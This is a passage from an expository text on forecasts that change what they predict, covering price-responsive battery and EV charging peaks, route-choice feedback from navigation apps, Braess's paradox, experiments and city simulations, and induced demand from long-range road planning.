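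Hirth reviewed 38 earlier simulations of electric vehicles, four of which let prices respond to charging. All four found lower peaks than fixed-price studies with similar numbers of cars, but three still found new peaks in some scenarios. In one of these, Verzijlbergh and colleagues simulated about 500 cars on a Dutch cable that serves 1,000 households. Cost-minimising charging raised the cable's peak by 47 percent with 15 GW of wind power in the country, but created no new peak with 2 GW. Charging as soon as the cars got home raised the peak by 35 percent. Lilienkamp and colleagues modelled 15 million German cars and found that charging still reached 40 GW in single hours. In Hirth's own simulations, vehicle charging peaks also rise with more wind and solar power, because prices then react less to extra load in the cheap hours.

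### A formula for the new peak

With responsive prices, the peak on a critical night is approximately

C* = B + σ√(rE)

B is what the homes would use without batteries in the hour when national net load is lowest. E is the energy that all the country's batteries charge that night, and σ is the local grid's share of it. The last quantity, r, is the rate at which national net load falls before its lowest point and rises after it, in gigawatts per hour. The derivation has four steps:

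1. If no owner can save money by switching hours, the price must be the same in every hour in which the batteries charge below full power.
2. Since the price rises with national net load, equal prices mean equal net load. Charging therefore fills the dip in net load up to a flat level, as water fills a valley.
3. If the dip is V-shaped, the filled part is a triangle. With depth D, it is 2D/r hours wide and has an area of D²/r. The area is the energy charged, E, so D = √(rE).
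4. Each local grid draws its share σ of the national charging, which is greatest at the bottom of the dip, where it equals D.

For the night of 9 to 10 December, r is 3.9 GW per hour and E is 76 GWh, so D = √(3.9 × 76) = 17.2 GW. That is 91 kW for each of the 190,000 grids. The homes on each grid use another 68 kW at that hour, for a total of 159 kW, which is 10 kW below the old peak.

| | Fixed prices, 10 January | Responsive prices, 10 December |
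|---|---|---|
| The homes' own load | 78 kW | 68 kW |
| Battery charging | 200 kW | 91 kW |
| Total by formula | 278 kW | 159 kW |
| Total in the full simulation | 278 kW | 163 kW |
| Old peak | 169 kW | 169 kW |

The transformer can handle the load in the second case, but a forecast based on past load would still predict 68 kW for an hour in which the homes and batteries draw 163 kW.

The formula does not include the steepness of the price curve, which affects how expensive the night becomes but not how charging spreads over the hours. Charger power does not appear either, provided that the dip lasts long enough for batteries to fill at less than full power. The opposite is true with fixed prices, where the height of the peak depends on charging power but not on battery size.

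Battery size therefore matters a lot when prices respond. Doubling the capacity of every battery in the country from 8 to 16 kWh multiplies the charging peak by √2, to 128 kW, and brings the total to 196 kW, well above the old peak. Batteries this large are not unusual. Those installed under Australia's rebate programme average about 25 kWh.

The close match between 159 and 163 kW is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula does not predict which night will be critical and Hirth took that night from the simulation. Hirth reports that the formula's results for other nights correlate only weakly with the simulated peaks. The match also depends on which storage counts towards E. Counting the simulation's 60 GWh of large-scale storage lowers the predicted total to 136 kW. Hirth leaves it out because, under the costs assumed, home batteries keep charging at night prices that are too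 high for large-scale storage. If large batteries were cheaper, they could keep charging at higher prices than home batteries, which would then charge less at the critical hour.

### Posted prices and local clusters

Hirth's simulated result depends on the assumption that retailers correctly predict how their customers' batteries will respond to prices. The batteries respond only after the day-ahead auction has fixed the price and retailers have passed it on, so charging can influence the price only through bids based on a forecast of that response. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* cites anecdotal evidence suggesting that retailers do not yet anticipate the response of electric cars. Trading firms could anticipate it instead, by noticing that power for the cheap hours regularly becomes more expensive after the auction and buying it in advance.

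Even retailers who try to anticipate the reaction may fail. Suppose a large fleet of identical batteries needs 20 GWh and can charge at either 2 am or 3 am. Retailers expect 10 GWh in each hour and bid for that, which makes the two prices nearly equal. If 3 am turns out a hundredth of a cent cheaper, every battery charges at 3 am. The next day, retailers bid for 20 GWh at 3 am, which makes that hour more expensive, so every battery charges at 2 am. *The overlooked price feedback* says this kind of flipping can occur when prices are posted and batteries are identical. Real-time prices are stable if demand is less elastic than supply, but the demand of identical batteries is infinitely elastic when prices are equal.

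Differences between batteries make the total response more gradual and so easier to predict. Another remedy is a contract that gives the retailer control of the battery in return for a discount, so that the retailer can carry out the split it bid for. Hirth's program computes the balanced outcome directly and assumes that households follow it. The simulations therefore show that a charging pattern without a large rebound peak exists, but not that a market with posted prices would produce it.

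A time-of-use tariff fixes cheap and expensive periods long in advance, so its prices cannot respond to demand, like the fixed prices in the simulations. In a simulation of 400 Massachusetts households that Hirth cites, Turk and colleagues found that electric cars all started charging when the cheap period began. With cars in half of the homes, the new demand peak was 60 percent above the old one. Some grid companies want network charges that vary by time of day to protect local grids, but charges set in advance can synchronise batteries in the same way.

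Clusters are a further problem, because the national price reflects the average grid. If only half of Germany's local grids have batteries, with 50 in each, E falls to 38 GWh, σ doubles to 1/95,000, and the formula again gives a peak of 196 kW. Hirth calculates that even a grid with 57 batteries exceeds its old peak if the average elsewhere stays at 50. In the simulations of electric vehicles, the adjusted peak rose by roughly half when the cars were concentrated in half of the grids, and by about three quarters when they were in a quarter of them.

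The results also depend on the household data. The main simulations of home batteries use synthetic load profiles. When Hirth replaced these with measured ones, the peak was higher with batteries than without them, even though prices responded. It was still well below the peak with fixed prices. This suggests that the price response greatly reduces rebound peaks, but that the 6 percent fall is less certain.

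### Field evidence

The clearest field evidence on home batteries comes from Great Britain, where Lopez Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 708 installations in low-income households, choosing at random whom to encourage to take part. According to the summary in *The overlooked price feedback*, electricity was cheapest from 2 to 5 am and most expensive from 4 to 7 pm. After installation, the average household drew the most power at 2 am, about 40 percent more than at its former evening peak.

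The peak came at the start of the cheap period. The price was the same for three hours, so households paid the same whether their batteries started charging at 2 am or 3 am. The study therefore confirms that real batteries behave as the fixed-price simulations assume. It cannot test whether responsive prices would spread the charging, because the tariff did not change with demand. It also measured an average household, whereas a local transformer may serve many homes without batteries.

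For electric cars, Hirth lists six studies based on field trials or meter data. Five found a new peak, four of them under time-of-use tariffs. One of these, *Herding from uncoordinated smart charging of EVs* (Samende, 2025), describes a British trial with 96 households. The trial found a new peak at the local transformer when smart charging was not coordinated with network conditions.

Two of the six studies examined tariffs that follow the wholesale price. Brylle and colleagues found a new peak in Denmark, while Brinkel and colleagues found none in the Netherlands. Neither result is much evidence for or against Hirth's main claim, because there are still too few cars on such tariffs to move the national price much, and retailers may not be anticipating what those cars do. Testing the claim properly would require a country where a large share of homes has price-controlled batteries or cars.

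### Charging games and learned responses

If the price reflected the load on the local transformer instead of the national average, a cluster of cars charging together would raise the price they pay. In *Charging Games in Networks of Electrical Vehicles*, Beaude, Lasaulce and Hennebel (2015) analysed a game in which each car picks a time to start and then charges without interruption, at a cost that depends on the total load on the transformer while it charges. The game always has an equilibrium, a set of start times where no driver can gain by changing only their own.

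The proof uses a potential function, a single number for the whole set of start times that rises whenever one driver switches to a cheaper time. With a finite number of start times, it cannot rise forever, so drivers who take turns switching must eventually stop at an equilibrium. If they all switch at once, they can keep moving from hour to hour without settling. With few cars there may be several equilibria, but in the limit of very many small users there is only one. If these users are also identical and the background load meets certain conditions, the equilibrium costs the grid no more than the best central plan would.

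Beaude and colleagues assume that drivers know what each start time will cost. A company that sets charging prices has a different problem, because it does not know how customers will react. Wood, Zamzam and Dall'Anese (2023), in *Solving Decision-Dependent Games by Learning from Feedback*, studied competing providers of charging stations, where demand at each station depends on everyone's prices. Their method has three phases:

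1. Sampling: the providers post randomly chosen test prices at the same time and record the demand at their own stations.
2. Learning: each provider fits a model of how its demand depends on all the prices.
3. Optimisation: the providers use these models to calculate prices from which none of them would gain by deviating alone. They need no further data from drivers.

An example with a single provider shows what the learning phase adds. Suppose demand is 9 − 0.5x at price x, and the provider wants to maximise revenue minus x²/2, a penalty on high prices that Wood and colleagues also use. If the provider treats the latest demand as given, its best price equals that demand. Repeatedly setting the price this way brings it to 6, the performatively stable price. Demand is then also 6, and the objective is 36 − 18 = 18. A provider that has learned the demand curve can calculate the performatively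 optimal price, 4.5, which raises demand to 6.75 and the objective to its maximum of 20.25.

Sampling error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of test prices, but testing more prices does not reduce the error from choosing the wrong kind of model. For example, a straight line cannot describe a fleet that moves all at once when one station becomes slightly cheaper.

Wood and colleagues tested their method in a simulation, using a year of real demand data from six charging stations. They assumed, without measuring drivers' reactions to prices, that a one-unit price rise lowers a station's own demand by 1/18 of a unit and raises demand at each other station by the same amount, with small random errors to imitate learning. For six stations, these slopes give a combined reaction of one third. The method's convergence guarantee requires a combined reaction below one half,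 a limit that slopes of 1/12 would reach.

An operator can also correct prices while customers respond, without learning the demand curve first. Suppose a street draws 200 kW, the limit is 150 kW, and the operator believes each extra cent lowers the load by 20 kW when it actually lowers it by 10 kW. The operator raises the price by 2.5 cents, and the load falls only to 175 kW. If the operator keeps measuring the load and applying the same rule to the remaining excess, the load falls to 162.5 kW, then 156.25 kW, and approaches 150 kW, even though the assumed response is wrong by a factor of two. But if customers reacted three times as strongly as the operator believed, each correction would overshoot by more than the last, so the operator has to keep its price changes small.

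In *Demand Response Under Stochastic, Price-Dependent User Behavior*, Cavraro, Bernstein and Dall'Anese (2026) developed a method of this kind for many groups of customers whose responses are partly random. They tested it in simulations of a standard network with 37 connection points. The true responses varied between 0 and 2, but the operator assumed a value of 1 for everyone. The operator kept average power close to the limit by measuring the total load and correcting the prices. When prices were calculated in advance from the same wrong assumption, average power was far from the limit. Even with the corrections, poor estimates still led the operator to charge some groups too much and others too little.

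Performatively stable prices also failed to keep load within the limit in these simulations. The rule that produces them treats load as given when it sets the price, so it does not raise the price to relieve an overloaded network. Lauand and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Online Feedback Optimization for Constrained Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, nevertheless aim for a stable point, because finding the optimal one requires knowledge of how customers respond. Their simulated operator can also adjust the output of solar panels, so it can control total power without relying on the price. The operator stayed within a bounded distance of the stable point over 10,000 steps while demand kept changing. Smaller price steps reduce the effect of random noise but make the operator slower to follow demand, so some error remains at any step size.

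Both simulations assume that customers react at once and that their load depends only on the current price, so electricity they do not use while the price is high never returns as later demand. That may be realistic for lighting, but a car that stops charging at noon still needs the energy before its next trip. Cavraro and colleagues simulated high prices from 10 am to 3 pm. With real cars, the return to the normal price at 3 pm could cause a rebound peak in demand that their model leaves out.

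## Travel-time forecasts and route choice

Drivers who follow the same navigation app can crowd a road, much as batteries that respond to the same price charge in the same cheap hour. Travel-time forecasts are self-defeating because a longer predicted time keeps drivers away, which shortens the actual trip.

Suppose 1,000 people drive from one suburb to the city centre every morning, by route A or route B. Each route takes 10 + n/50 minutes, where n is the number of drivers on it. With 500 drivers on each, both take 20 minutes.

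Now 200 of these drivers install an app that uses yesterday's travel time on each route as its forecast. The other 800 split evenly between the routes. Yesterday 400 drivers used A, which took 18 minutes, and 600 used B, which took 22. The app forecasts 18 minutes for A, so all its users go there. That puts 600 drivers on A and 400 on B, so A takes 22 minutes and B takes 18. Tomorrow the app will recommend B, and the travel times will swap again.

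The app's users fare worst, spending 22 minutes on the road every day. Drivers without the app average 20 minutes, because half of them are on the faster route on any given day. An app user who did the opposite of what the app recommended would arrive in 18 minutes.

Not everyone changes route to save a few seconds, so a real response is usually more gradual. Suppose that drivers split evenly when the two forecasts are equal, and that k of them switch to the faster route for each minute of difference. If the forecast for B is d minutes longer than the forecast for A, then 500 + kd drivers take A and 500 − kd take B. Route A takes 20 + kd/50 minutes and route B takes 20 − kd/50, so

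B's time − A's time = −(k/25) × d

The response slope is −k/25. Forecasts that repeat the last outcome settle if this slope is above −1, that is, if k is below 25.

| Day | Drivers on A if k = 10 | Drivers on A if k = 25 | Drivers on A if k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 540 | 600 | 620 |
| 3 | 484 | 400 | 356 |
| 4 | 506 | 600 | 673 |
| 5 | 497 | 400 | 293 |

The limit of 25 depends on how steeply delay rises with traffic. Kreindler's *Peakhour Road Congestion Pricing* found that delay in Bangalore rises roughly in a straight line with traffic density, as in this example. Engineers often use a steeper curve, the Bureau of Public Roads formula, in which delay rises with a power of the traffic volume. If each route took 10 × (1 + (n/500)⁴) minutes, an even split would still give 20 minutes, but each extra driver would add four times as much delay. The forecasts would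 then settle only if k were below 6.25.

### How traffic models represent a forecast

On a real trip, queues grow and shrink while the driver is on the way, so a useful forecast has to cover the time when the driver will reach each road. The standard model for this comes from the economist William Vickrey. Each road has a free-flow time, which is how long it takes when empty, and a capacity, which is the number of cars it can let through per minute. When cars arrive faster than that, a queue forms, and the travel time is

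free-flow time + queue length / capacity

The free-flow time and the capacity are fixed, so forecasting travel times comes down to forecasting queues.

Most models with Vickrey's queues use one of two kinds of forecast. With current-time information, drivers expect every queue to stay as long as it is now and choose their route again at each junction. With perfect foresight, they know how long each queue will be when they reach it. Perfect foresight is the fixed-point forecast for a road network, since it is correct once everyone has reacted to it. Researchers justify it by assuming that commuters learn good routes over many trips.

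The two assumptions can lead to very different traffic. *Machine-Learned Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (Graf, Harks and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that current-time information can keep drivers driving in circles forever, even on a network with only two pairs of origins and destinations. Each time they approach a queue, another route looks faster. Drivers with perfect foresight never do this, because a loop only adds to their travel time.

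Graf and colleagues replace both assumptions with a general one. Each group of drivers has a predictor, a rule that forecasts every queue at every later time from the queues observed so far. In a dynamic prediction equilibrium, drivers enter a road only if it is on the fastest route according to their predictor's forecast at that moment. An equilibrium can contain forecasts that are wrong every day, because the definition requires only that drivers act on them.

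Such an equilibrium exists on any network if each predictor meets three conditions:

1. It is continuous, so a small change in the observed queues changes the forecast only a little.
2. It uses only past and present data.
3. It respects first-in, first-out order. If one car enters a road after another, the predictor never has it leaving earlier.

The proof constructs the traffic flow in short time steps. Each step is shorter than the free-flow travel time on the shortest road, so every car that reaches a junction from another road during a step was already on that road when the step began. Continuity then guarantees that the traffic at each junction can be split in a way that agrees with the forecasts. Perfect foresight does not meet the second condition, but other researchers had already proved that its equilibrium exists.

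An example from Graf and colleagues shows why continuity matters. Each minute, 200 cars choose between a narrow road, which takes one minute without a queue and lets through 100 cars a minute, and a wide road, which takes two minutes and never has a queue. The predictor gives the correct queue length on the narrow road while the queue is below 100 cars, but predicts 200 cars once it reaches 100.

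For the first minute, everyone takes the narrow road, and the queue grows to 100 cars. The road's forecast travel time then jumps from two minutes to three. If drivers avoid it, the queue immediately drops below 100 and the narrow road looks faster again. If enough drivers keep entering to hold the queue at 100, they are choosing a road they expect to take a minute longer. Neither pattern is an equilibrium, for much the same reason that no forecast came true for the factories that all reacted at 49 GW.

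### Learned predictors and noisy ones

Graf and colleagues also tested a linear regression that predicts the queue on a road from ten past observations of that queue and of the queues on neighbouring roads. They fitted it to simulated traffic in which everyone used current-time information, then compared it with four other rules. One ignores queues, one assumes that they stay constant, and two extend their recent growth in a straight line.

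On a small invented network with five roads, each rule guided a fifth of the traffic. The learned predictor gave the shortest average travel time. The rule that ignores queues came second, ahead of all three simple rules that react to them. Its users always split evenly between two routes with equal free-flow times. It probably did well because the other drivers were heading for the same short queues, although Graf and colleagues do not test this explanation.

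The results were different on the road networks of Sioux Falls and central Tokyo. Ignoring queues was generally the worst rule there, and the learned predictor did about as well as the remaining ones. But in these tests only a very small flow of cars used each rule, while all other traffic used current-time information, as in the training data. These results therefore show how well a predictor works for a driver when few others use it. They don't show what would happen if everyone switched to the learned predictor, or if its owner retrained it on the resulting traffic.

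*Stochastic Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (Graf, Harks and Markl, 2024) allows for random errors in the predictions. Measurements of traffic are noisy, so two drivers at the same junction may disagree about which route is fastest. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists and is unique if the errors follow a well-behaved probability distribution. When all drivers see the same forecast and two routes tie, any split of drivers between them is consistent with the forecast. Random errors remove this ambiguity because their distribution determines what share of drivers takes each route.

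Errors can also reduce the day-to-day swings in the two-route example. Suppose each of the 200 app users misjudges the difference between the routes by up to 10 minutes in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Each minute of forecast difference then moves 10 drivers, so k is 10 and the forecasts settle. If the errors are never larger than 4 minutes, k rises to 25 and the swings persist. If all 1,000 drivers use the app, the swings persist even with errors of up to 20 minutes. Using yesterday's times as today's forecast therefore works less well as an app becomes more precise and more popular.

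### Correct forecasts on an inefficient network

If the app finds the fixed point, every forecast is correct and each driver takes a route at least as fast as any other. Traffic engineers call this a Wardrop equilibrium. In the two-route example, it is the even split, which also has the lowest average travel time. On other networks, every forecast can be correct even though a different distribution of drivers across the routes would make every trip faster.

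The best-known case is Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's trip longer. Suppose 1,000 drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has a narrow section that takes n/50 minutes when n drivers use it and a wide section that always takes 25 minutes. On one route the narrow section comes first, and on the other it comes last. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 10 + 25 = 35 minutes.

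The city then opens a very short link between the midpoints of the routes, so that drivers can use both narrow sections and avoid both wide ones. At first this trip takes only 20 minutes, so drivers switch to it. Once all 1,000 have switched, each narrow section takes 20 minutes and the trip takes 40. An app that forecasts 40 minutes through the link and 45 minutes by either old route is correct, and no driver acting alone can save time by ignoring it. Yet everyone would save five minutes if nobody used the link.

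In *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) simulated individual cars on Braess's network to test whether live information would keep drivers out of such an equilibrium. The paradox still occurred, both when drivers relied on their own past trips and when they used information similar to that from navigation apps.

Drivers can also lose time by learning about a road that already exists. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) study networks in which groups of drivers know different roads, and each driver takes the fastest route made up of roads they know. In one example, roads P and Q lead from the start to a junction, R and S lead from the junction to the destination, and a fifth road goes from the start directly to the destination. One unit of traffic can stand for 1,000 drivers and one unit of travel time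 for 10 minutes. 3,250 drivers know Q, R and the direct road, and another 1,000 know P, S and the direct road. The larger group then learns about P.

| Road | Minutes with n thousand drivers | Drivers before | Drivers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, to the junction | 5n | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Q, to the junction | 7.5 + 10n | 750 | 0 |
| R, from the junction | 13.3n | 750 | 1,500 |
| S, from the junction | 20 | 1,000 | 0 |
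| Direct road | 10n | 2,500 | 2,750 |

Before the change, every trip takes 25 minutes. Afterwards, some drivers in the larger group combine P with R. Their cars slow traffic on P, so the smaller group switches from P and S to the direct road. Every trip now takes 27.5 minutes, including those of the drivers who received the extra information.

Acemoglu and colleagues work out exactly which networks are safe from this. Drivers who learn about more roads can never end up worse off if the network is a chain of sections, and within each section every route includes at least one road that no other route uses. On any other network, some combination of travel times produces the paradox. The example fails the test because P, Q, R and S each belong to more than one route. Few real road networks would pass it, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, so the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. (That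 is a statement about what can happen on a network, not about how often it does.)

A planner who could assign routes would avoid these losses. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study in which socially optimal routes cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30 percent and shortened individual trips by one to three minutes. Such routing generally requires some drivers to take a slower route than the best one available to them, which better forecasts alone would not persuade them to do.

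### Route choice in the laboratory

Accurate information can raise travel times even when drivers know every road. Suppose that 1,000 drivers choose between a bridge and a ring road, and let n be the number who choose a given route. The ring road takes 10 + n/50 minutes. The bridge takes n/25 minutes on good days and, because of roadworks, 26 minutes on bad days however many drivers use it. Good and bad days are equally likely.

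| | Drivers on the bridge | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows which kind of day it is | 425 | 21.5 minutes |
| Everyone knows, good day | 500 | 20 minutes |
| Everyone knows, bad day | 200 | 26 minutes |

When drivers have correct information, their average travel time over both kinds of day rises from 21.5 to 23 minutes. On bad days, they switch from the bridge to the ring road. This doesn't make the bridge any faster, and each extra car on the ring road slows all the others.

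Experiments with real people have produced losses of this kind. *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014) reports a laboratory test on a two-route network in which participants learned the conditions on each route before they chose. The information increased travel costs, as is possible in theory. Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2015) got a different result in *Route vs. Segment*, which compared people who received information during the trip with people who did not. Those without it switched routes more often, but their switches cancelled out, and the overall pattern of route choices did not differ significantly between the groups.

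The effect of information can also change as people gain experience. In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, Noussair and Qiao (2026) had 48 groups of six people, in China and the United States, choose between two routes for 40 rounds at a time. Each driver lost points equal to the number of drivers on their route if they took the wide one, or twice that number if they took the narrow one. The best result is four drivers on the wide route and two on the narrow one, with everyone losing 4 points. This is also an equilibrium, so correct forecasts and efficient traffic coincide in this experiment, and any loss above 4 points comes from poor coordination.

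Each group played under three conditions. After every round, either nobody, half the group or the whole group saw how many drivers had used each route. The others saw only their own earnings, which included a random amount and so revealed the traffic only roughly. The *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025) give these average costs:

| Who saw the traffic on both routes | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 31–40 | All 40 rounds |
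|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.58 |
| Half the group | 4.57 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Everyone | 4.72 | 4.34 | 4.51 |

Each group played three conditions. These averages exclude the last one, because groups that played the no-information condition last did better than groups that played it first.

Compared with the uninformed groups, informing everyone made traffic worse in the first ten rounds and better in the last ten. Both differences are statistically significant, but the two effects roughly cancel out over all 40 rounds. When everyone had information, the number of drivers on the wide route also varied more at first and less by the end. This fits the two-route example if people begin by switching to the route that was faster last time and later respond less strongly.

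The late benefit is less certain outside the Chinese groups. With all three conditions included, full information lowered the cost of the last ten rounds from 4.49 to 4.30 in China. In the United States, which had only 12 groups, the cost fell from 4.52 to 4.48, and the difference was not significant.

Noussair and Qiao also simulated the game with a standard model of learning, in which players come to favour choices that have worked well or would have worked well. When half the group had information, the model predicted that informed players would pay more than uninformed ones because they would overreact together. But in the last ten rounds with real participants, informed players paid less, averaging 4.37 points compared with 4.48 for uninformed players. A model in which people rely on a sample of two or three past rounds matched their behaviour better.

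Participants in the experiment receive information about past traffic and make their own forecasts, whereas an app also recommends a route. Each participant makes up a sixth of all traffic and plays the same game 40 times in a row. Commuters may learn in a similar way on a road they use daily. Tourists on an unfamiliar road are more like participants in the first ten rounds, when giving everyone information did harm.

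### Simulations of whole cities

Whether an app shortens the average trip depends on the share of drivers who use it. Suppose that in the two-route example 600 drivers usually take B and 400 take A, and an app based on typical traffic recommends A. If 100 drivers switch from B to A, each route carries 500 drivers and the average trip falls from 20.4 to 20 minutes. If 200 switch, A has 600 drivers and the average is back to 20.4 minutes. If 300 switch, it rises to 21.6 minutes.

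Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, found a similar pattern in simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. They estimated morning-peak trips from the GPS records of private cars and obtained routes for them from six navigation services, including Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. They then raised the share of drivers following a service from zero to 100 percent in steps of ten percentage points, and ran each simulation ten times with different drivers following the service. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations to imitate imperfect knowledge.

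| | Florence | Milan | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the number of road segments in use when everyone follows a service | 12–14% | 4–7% | 10–14% |
| Share of CO₂ emissions on main roads, from no users to all users | 18% to 36% | 10% to 26% | 26% to 34% |
| Share of users with the lowest emissions in heavy traffic | 70–80% | 60–100%, depending on the service | 20–70%, depending on the service |

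In heavy traffic, emissions fell as the first drivers followed a service, but in most cases the benefit levelled off or shrank as more drivers followed it. The results were worst in Rome, where emissions with Bing Maps were lowest when 20 percent of drivers followed it. At high levels of use, they were up to 9 percent above the level without any service. Google Maps and two other services also raised emissions in Rome when most drivers followed them. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19 to 22 percent when all drivers followed them.

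Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from which roads the services favour. In Rome the services sent drivers to main roads that were already busy, while in Milan they sent them to main roads with spare capacity. A TomTom setting designed to save fuel followed the same pattern. A route that saves fuel for one car may not save fuel when thousands of cars take it.

The simulation leaves out part of the feedback loop. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates to keep accidents and roadworks out of the data, so the services relied on typical traffic and did not account for the congestion that their own routes caused in the simulation. Live data might lead a service to spread drivers over more roads, which would reduce the effects found in the simulation. It might also make the routes alternate between fast and slow, as in the two-route example.

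Google researchers Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) included live traffic in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, which simulated a day in December 2020 in Salt Lake City. In the baseline, cars followed routes that drivers had actually taken, according to phone location records. In the comparison, a random group as large as Google Maps' real user base took the route that was fastest at departure, based on simulated travel times updated every ten minutes. These drivers saved 6.5 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their CO₂ emissions on average. Those whose route changed saved 12.5 percent of their time.

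The study reports time savings only for drivers the app guided. In the two-route example, the first 100 drivers to switch from B to A cut their trips by 9 percent, from 22 minutes to 20. But the average trip becomes only 2 percent shorter, because the 400 drivers already on A lose two minutes each. The average saving across Salt Lake City may have been more or less than 6.5 percent, and drivers without the app may have saved or lost time.

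The study's estimate of the savings may be too low, because many drivers in the baseline may already have been using an app and traffic was light during the pandemic. Arora and colleagues expect larger savings on busier roads and from apps that change the route during the trip. The Italian results are a reason for more caution, since the services there reduced emissions in most light-traffic cases but sometimes raised them in heavy traffic. The two studies are compatible if Salt Lake City had few enough app users and enough spare road space that day.

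### Evidence from real roads

A forecast with few users is easy to evaluate because it has almost no effect on traffic. *Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise* (Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues, 2005) describes JamBayes, an early service that more than 2,500 people in the Seattle area used. It predicted when 22 bottlenecks would jam or clear. On recorded traffic, its predictions of when a jam would clear were within 15 minutes of the actual time in 65 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the bottleneck. Such a test would be unreliable for an app with millions of users, because a different forecast would have produced different traffic.

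Daamen and Hoogendoorn worked on a Dutch experiment that followed 32 commuters for two months in 2011 with GPS devices and travel diaries. A study of this size can measure how individual drivers respond to information, but 32 cars are too few to change the travel time on a main road. To measure the collective effect, researchers would need to change the forecasts for a large share of a city's drivers and compare the whole city's traffic with what it would otherwise have been. Comparing drivers who use the forecasts with those who don't is not enough, because a jam caused by users delays everyone.

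Small studies can help estimate the response slope. *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information* compared two kinds of travel-time information in a driving experiment on real roads. The kind of information drivers received affected their behavior, but the difference became insignificant once they knew the routes well. At first, drivers preferred a faster but less reliable route, and with experience they became more willing to take the reliable one. If this holds more widely, the same forecast diverts more traffic on a holiday weekend, when more drivers are on unfamiliar routes, than on an ordinary workday.

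Residents along a recommended route also react. Sanders (2018), in *Why traffic apps make congestion worse*, reports that residents have put up fake detour signs and tried to trick apps into sending cars elsewhere, and that many cities ban non-residents from certain streets during commuting hours. False reports from residents can make a forecast wrong before any driver has acted on it.

### Forecasts that include the app's own routes

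A service could include its own influence in the forecast. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Three Pillars Towards Next-Generation Routing System*, point out that current systems predict traffic first and then choose routes, without feeding those routes back into the prediction. They propose a response-aware forecast that works in a loop:

1. The service plans a route for each driver.
2. It adds up the planned routes to get the number of cars on every road at every moment.
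3. It simulates the travel times that this traffic would produce.
4. It finds the roads that would become congested, moves some drivers to other routes and repeats the simulation.

In the two-route example, this process would send 100 of the 200 app users to each route and correctly forecast 20 minutes for both. Showing everyone the same accurate forecast might not be enough to produce that split. If the forecast is 20 minutes for one route and 19.9 for the other, all 200 users may choose the second, just as identical batteries all charge in the cheaper of two hours with almost equal prices. The service has to recommend different routes to different drivers.

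The service also has to account for what all other drivers will do. Li and colleagues divide traffic into cars that the service guides and cars that it does not, and the service can plan routes only for the first group. If two apps each had 200 users and each calculated routes as if all other drivers would keep to their usual ones, both could send drivers to the same empty road. Alexandre Bayen, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Sanders's report that apps will prevent congestion only if they work together and send different people along different routes.

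### Congestion calendars

Forecasts can also influence when people travel. France's road information service, Bison Futé, publishes a calendar that marks the expected traffic on each day as green, orange, red or black, with black for the worst days. The calendar is partly meant to persuade holidaymakers to avoid the busiest days. If a Saturday marked red turns out orange, the forecast was wrong, but that may be because the calendar persuaded people to travel on another day.

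Suppose that 100,000 cars would leave a city on a Saturday and 60,000 on the Friday before, and that the calendar marks a day red if more than 90,000 cars are expected to leave. If 15 percent of the Saturday drivers leave on Friday instead, 85,000 cars leave on Saturday and 75,000 on Friday, both below the red threshold. If 40 percent switch, 60,000 leave on Saturday and 100,000 on Friday, so the jam moves to Friday.

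Such a large shift is less likely with a coloured calendar than with a navigation app. Changing route takes a driver almost no effort, while leaving a day earlier may mean a day off work or another night in a hotel. In Kreindler's field experiment in Bangalore, which charged commuters for driving at busy times and tracked their trips by GPS, people were moderately inflexible about when they travelled. However, the experiment measured the response to a charge, and drivers receive no money for changing their plans in response to a calendar.

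A calendar is also published long before the trip, so forecasters cannot correct it as traffic builds up. They can learn from one year to the next only if they can tell how many drivers avoided Saturday because of the calendar. If they assume that a Saturday was quiet regardless of the calendar and mark it green the following year, the drivers who had avoided it may come back.

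## Long-range planning forecasts for roads and power

A forecast of heavy traffic tonight tends to reduce traffic (a negative response slope), while a forecast of heavy traffic in 20 years can increase it (a positive slope). Drivers who hear tonight's forecast can only change their route, departure time or plans. A 20-year forecast gives planners time to widen the road. The extra lanes make driving faster, which attracts drivers who would otherwise have stayed away.

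Whether a traffic forecast is self-fulfilling or self-defeating also depends on how planners respond, since they could charge drivers instead of building roads. Goodwin (2026), in *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a paper for Britain's Department for Transport, describes modelling by officials for a 2006 government study. The modelling suggested that charging drivers the full cost of their trips to society would cut traffic by 7 percent and congestion by 52 percent, and that Britain would then need up to 80 percent less new road capacity from 2015. A forecast that leads to such a charge is self-defeating even over 20 years.

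When planners do build, the slope has two parts. Suppose they add c percent of road capacity for each percent of growth they forecast, and each percent of capacity adds e percent of traffic. If traffic would grow by a percent without new roads and the forecast is f percent, actual growth is roughly

y = a + (c × e) f

so the response slope b is c × e. Take a = 8, c = 0.5 and e = 1. A forecast of 20 percent leads planners to add 10 percent of capacity, and traffic grows by 18 percent. The forecast looks nearly right, although more than half of the growth came from the new roads. The fixed-point forecast is 8 / (1 − 0.5) = 16 percent.

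### How a forecast becomes a road, and how the road fills

1. Planners forecast traffic with and without the proposed road, typically for several decades.
2. They estimate how much time the road would save. A higher forecast makes congestion without the road look worse, so the saving looks larger and approval becomes more likely.
3. The road opens, and trips become faster.
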